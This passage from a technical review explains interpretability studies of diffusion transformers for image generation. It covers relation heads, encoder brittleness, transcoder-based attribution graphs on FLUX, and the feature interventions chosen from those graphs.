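A simplified head shows what such a gradient does. The query for each position is its coordinates $(x, y)$, which run from −1 to 1 with $y$ pointing up, and the key for "above" is (0, 2). The score is 2 at the top edge, 0 in the middle and −2 at the bottom. If the only other token has a score of 0, the softmax gives "above" a weight of 0.88 at the top, 0.50 in the middle and 0.12 at the bottom. Positions near the top therefore receive much more of the value vector of "above", which marks where the first object belongs. The same mechanism handles diagonal relations. In the trained model, the map for "below and right"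 was the sum of the maps for "below" and "right".

The object head becomes active later, around steps 4 to 8. According to Wang and colleagues, it uses the tag to determine which image tokens should take their shape from which word.

Preventing the relation head from attending to relation words lowered relation accuracy from 67% to 33%, while doing the same to other heads had negligible effects. An accuracy of 33% is close to chance. The scoring accepts "upper right" as "above", so two shapes placed at random within the area used in training would satisfy it about 30% of the time. Li and Wang's ablation of one head in a small model caused a similar drop.

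Ablating the object head lowered shape accuracy only from 90% to 76%. No other single head had a noticeable effect on shape, so the rest of the shape information probably comes from several heads, none of which is necessary on its own.

These ablations don't show that one head feeds the other, so Wang and colleagues tested this with artificial image tokens. The tokens contained only position encodings and, at chosen places, the output of the relation head (the "tag"). When they passed these tokens to the object head, the tagged places attended to "square". Without the tag, there was no obvious pattern. The tag is therefore enough to direct the object head, at least in the maps they show. Removing the tag from an ordinary run and checking where the object head attends would show whether the tag is also necessary.

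The relation heads appeared in three of the four model sizes. The smallest model had none and almost never got the relation right.

### The same task with T5

With the pretrained T5 encoder, the DiT learned the task about equally well but solved it differently. Each word's vector now contained information about the whole sentence, and attention synopsis found no clear relation head. Hiding the relation words from the DiT barely mattered. Hiding the second shape word lowered shape, colour-binding and relation accuracy by 50%, while hiding the first lowered relation accuracy by 15%. The model was thus taking nearly everything from one token, the second shape word. (It also needed the end-of-sentence token, without which denoising collapsed.)

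To find the relation inside that token, Wang and colleagues modelled its vector as a sum:

$$V = V_{\text{shape 2}} + V_{\text{colour 2}} + V_{\text{shape 1}} + V_{\text{relation}}.$$

The relation accounted for 12% of the variance in T5's output and 21% after the small network that processes the DiT's text input. When the researchers replaced the relation word's vector with $V_{\text{relation}}$ in the score formula, they found a head in layer 3 with the familiar gradients. They also subtracted the vector for "lower left" from the shape word's vector and added three times the vector for "lower right". In their examples, the objects moved accordingly and kept their shapes and colours.

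This circuit breaks easily. The training captions never had "the" before an object, and adding it before the second object affected models with different encoders very differently. The table gives relation accuracy in per cent for the largest model of each type.

| Text encoder | Usual caption | "the" before the second object |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 84.3 | 86.2 |
| T5 | 80.8 | 49.8 |
| CLIP | 75.9 | 78.2 |

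In the T5 model, adding "the" to the caption moved the first object an average of about 33 pixels to the left relative to the second, in pictures 128 pixels wide. The objects were still correct. Wang and colleagues explain that "the" changes the T5 vector of the shape word along the same directions that encode relations, so the DiT responds as if the caption had named a different relation.

They conclude that reading the relation from an object word is brittle. The CLIP model is a counterexample, because it also depended mostly on the second shape word but adding "the" did not harm it. The brittleness must therefore come partly from how T5 encodes the extra word. Training on more varied captions might also remove it.

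The researchers then tried their tools on PixArt-Sigma, a full-size pretrained model. It placed objects so unreliably that only eight of 30 object pairs were usable. For the prompt "A dog is on the left of a human", most of the spatial information was in the relation word, with some in the nouns. Using the score formula, they identified three candidate heads, but they note that a matching gradient is only a reason to test a head by ablation.

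### Replacing feed-forward layers with transcoders

Wang and colleagues knew in advance which words and regions to look for. In a model trained on all kinds of pictures, researchers first have to find out what the intermediate parts represent. Sparse autoencoders supply candidate features but don't show how those features affect one another. This is because a feature's influence on later features passes through feed-forward layers (MLPs), where it depends nonlinearly on everything else that is active.

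A transcoder gets around this by standing in for the layer. It predicts the layer's output from its input $x$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

As in an SAE, each sparse feature has an encoder vector and a decoder direction $d_i$. If the output of one transcoder goes straight into another, the strength of the connection between a feature in the first and a feature in the second is the dot product of the first feature's decoder direction and the second feature's encoder vector, so it is the same for every picture.

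Mazur and colleagues built DifFRACT on this idea, adapting a method from language models. They worked on FLUX.1[schnell], a four-step MM-DiT. Its first 19 blocks have separate weights for text and image, and the other 38 use the same weights for both. They trained 32 transcoders with 49,152 features each, one for text tokens and one for image tokens in each of the first 16 blocks. As in TIDE, they scaled and shifted the input according to the denoising step. This made little difference for image tokens, but without it the error for text tokens in one block doubled.

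At equal sparsity, the transcoders matched or slightly outperformed SAEs of the same design at three blocks. But when all 32 transcoders replaced the original layers at once, the final latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the originals. The images kept their composition, but textures and small objects changed.

### One edge of an attribution graph

To trace a circuit, the researchers choose a prompt, a denoising step and a target, which is one feature at one position. They run the model once and store its internal values. Then they build a version that gives the same output for this input but is easier to analyse. It fixes the attention weights and normalisation factors at their stored values, and replaces each feed-forward layer with its transcoder plus the transcoder's error, stored as a constant. With the set of active features also fixed, the remaining computation is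 linear, so the target's input is an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, errors and the model's inputs.

The contribution of feature $i$, which is one edge of the graph, is

$$A_i = f_i\,(g\odot\gamma)\cdot d_i.$$

Here $f_i$ is the feature's strength and $d_i$ is its decoder direction. The block scales its feed-forward output by the vector $\gamma$ before adding it to the residual stream. The gradient $g$ measures how much the target's input changes when the residual stream changes just after that block. A single backward pass gives $g$ for all blocks and positions.

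In an invented example with two coordinates, $g\odot\gamma$ is (0.5, −0.2). A feature of strength 4 with direction (0.6, 0.8) contributes 4 × (0.30 − 0.16) = 0.56. A feature of strength 2 with direction (−0.8, 0.6) contributes 2 × (−0.40 − 0.12) = −1.04, so it suppresses the target. If the prompt embeddings contribute 1.50 and the transcoder errors 0.20, the target's total input before the ReLU is 1.22 plus a constant.

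Finding the edges into each earlier feature takes another backward pass. The program runs up to 1,000 of these passes per graph, starting with the features that seem to matter most, which takes about 40 minutes on one H100 graphics card. For a target among the image tokens, the median graph has about 10,000 vertices at this stage. The program then merges vertices that represent the same feature at different positions and removes those with little influence, which leaves about 310 vertices and 16,000 edges. People still have to group the remaining vertices into something they can describe.

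*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies essentially the same edge rule to Gemma-3-4b-it, a model that answers questions about images. Human experts also derive the final circuit from the graph there.

The edges are exact only for the simplified model, so Mazur and colleagues checked them against the original. They took the 30 most influential features in each of 86 graphs, ablated them one at a time in FLUX itself, and measured how much the other 29 changed. The average rank correlation with the graph's predictions was 0.68 for image targets and 0.55 for text targets. The graphs therefore capture much of how the features influence each other, but many individual edges will be misleading.

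### From the prompt to the picture

As denoising proceeds, image features draw less on the prompt and more on the image. In FLUX.1[schnell], most of this shift happened between the first and second steps. Mazur and colleagues repeated the analysis at matching noise levels on FLUX.1[dev], which takes 50 steps, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which takes 40. The table gives the percentage from image tokens.

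| Noise level | FLUX.1[schnell] | FLUX.1[dev] | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure noise) | 10.1 | 22.1 | 8.5 |
| about 0.75 | 71.4 | 80.4 | 31.0 |
| about 0.5 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 43.8 |
| about 0.25 | 94.6 | 93.9 | 63.9 |

A low share is expected at the start because the image tokens contain only noise. The two FLUX models agree closely in the later steps, which are more informative. Stable Diffusion 3.5 draws on the prompt much longer. At the lowest noise level, 17% of its contributions still came directly from the text embeddings, compared with about 1% in the FLUX models. Editing text features at a step too late to work in FLUX might therefore still work in Stable Diffusion 3.5, though the study didn't test this.

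### Interventions chosen from graphs

Researchers can use a graph to choose which features to change, then look at the finished picture to see whether the graph was right. Mazur and colleagues ran ten such experiments on FLUX.1[schnell]. Annotators compared 4,099 pairs of original and altered pictures without knowing which intervention had produced the altered one. Five of the experiments had three annotators each, who agreed well, and the other five had only one.

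| Intervention suggested by the graph | Result | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress features for the context of "baseball bat" | Shape stays but identity is lost: 87.5% | Suppress the bat features: 27.1% |
| Suppress dog features and a feature that holds back cats | Dog becomes a cat: 36.1% | Suppress dog features only: 2.8% |
| Suppress an earlier feature for reflections | Water surface stays intact: 86.4% | Suppress a later one: 37.5% |
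| Weaken "left" features and strengthen "right" ones | Red object moves to the right half: 85% | Weaken "left" only: 39% |
| Strengthen "emptiness" features for "a room without a cat" | No cat: 12.5% | No intervention: 8.75% |

(The percentages for the water surface include only pictures in which the reflection faded or disappeared.)

The first two rows show what a graph can add to a ranked list of features. Context features respond to related words such as "batter" and "glove", so a search for features active on "baseball bat" would miss them. Suppressing them turned the bat into a plain stick. The cat-suppressing feature is active on the word "dog" and has negative edges to cat features. Inverting it alone never produced a cat, and suppressing the dog features alone produced one in 1 of 36 pictures. However, the combined intervention also changed the strength for the dog features from −60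 to −20, so the comparison doesn't isolate the suppressor's effect.

The success rate in the first row depends heavily on the judge. When a vision-language model relabelled the pictures, it counted many of the sticks as bats, and the rate fell from 87.5% to 37.5%. That was still higher than the rate for suppressing the bat features, as judged by the same model.

All these interventions multiply a feature's strength by a large number. Multiplying by −30 turns a strength of 2 into −60, so part of the effect may come from pushing the network into a state it never reached in training. In the reflection experiment, suppressing two low-ranked features by the same factor changed none of 85 pictures. This is some evidence against that explanation, but multiplication has little effect on a feature that is barely active, and low activity could be why these two ranked low.

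The left–right pair worked only in a narrow range of strengths. At 3 it did almost nothing, and at 30 most pictures degraded beyond recognition. The features resemble what Wang and colleagues found in their T5 model. FLUX also uses T5, and the "left" features are active across the phrase "red house on the left", not just on the location word. In both models, the location seems to be attached to the object's words before the image tokens receive it.

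In the "without a cat" experiment, features for emptiness were active on the word "without", but strengthening them did little to remove the cat. Suppressing the cat features removed it every time. Mazur and colleagues conclude that FLUX represents the negation correctly in the text tokens, but that the negation doesn't carry over to the image. Alternatively, the emptiness features may represent an empty or abandoned room rather than the absence of a cat.

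Features for numbers seem to push the count of objects up or down rather than set it to the number in their label. For prompts that asked for five objects, the average picture contained 5.31. Strengthening the "three" feature lowered this average to 4.33 and strengthening "seven" raised it to 8.05, but strengthening "five" also raised it, to 6.44.

### The white stop sign

FLUX usually draws a stop sign red even when the prompt asks for a white one. In the graph for an image feature that responds to red areas, the positive contributions from text features on the words "stop sign" outweigh the negative contributions from those for "white", which suggests why the sign stays red.

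Suppressing the red feature together with three of the associated text features produced the requested colour in 26 to 30 of 30 pictures for each of three prompts. Suppressing four features might work better than suppressing one simply because it changes more, so Mazur and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the other three. They used eight prompts with 30 pictures each, and the table gives the results as percentages.

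| Companions of the red feature | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention at all | 36.2 | 62.9 | 0.8 |
| None | 56.2 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Most active compared with a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 0.8 | 75.8 |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| Chosen from the graph | 82.1 | 4.2 | 13.8 |

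The graph did only slightly better than co-activation, which takes much less computation and needs no transcoder. The 5.4-point difference in colour isn't statistically significant. The gap in destroyed objects was 7.9 points according to the one annotator, but a statistically insignificant 2.5 points according to the vision-language model. The graph's features had also already worked on three of the eight prompts. On the other hand, nearly all the objects destroyed with the graph's features came from one prompt, for a blue strawberry, which failed all 30 times. A strawberry may be hard to recognise without the features that link it to red.

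The replication is more favourable to the graph. Of the pictures in which the unmodified model ignored the requested colour, the graph's choice corrected 81.9% in FLUX.1[dev] and 65.7% in Stable Diffusion 3.5, compared with 62.7% and 41.4% for co-activation. It also destroyed fewer objects (7.2% and 33.3%, compared with 31.3% and 57.6%). Only the vision-language model judged these pictures. The other interventions have not been replicated on either model.

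### What a graph leaves unexplained

Each graph explains the input to one feature at one position and one denoising step, and often explains only part of that input. For image targets, earlier features account for 46% of the explained quantity on average and errors for 30%, while the rest comes from the raw inputs and from what the program discarded. For text targets, features account for 84%. The graphs also stop at block 16 of 57, so they don't describe what happens to the effects of an intervention in the other 41 blocks before they appear in the image.

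The success rates don't show how often a randomly chosen graph would be right, because Mazur and colleagues followed up only the graphs that suggested a testable idea. They looked through about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs to find these cases. They kept each case whether or not its intervention worked, so the paper includes failures with negation and counting.

A more serious gap is that the graphs treat the attention weights as given. Those weights were central to explaining the small model, because its relation head works by turning a position and a word into a gradient.

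Researchers can test a route through attention by blocking it. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) does this in FLUX.2, which can take reference pictures along with a prompt. One intervention stops the text tokens from attending to the reference picture, and another stops the image tokens from doing so. If a property of the reference disappears from the output under only one intervention, it must have travelled by the route that intervention blocked. Because each intervention blocks attention for a whole group of tokens, this method can establish that the text tokens pass on what a reference shows, but it can't identify which features carry that information.
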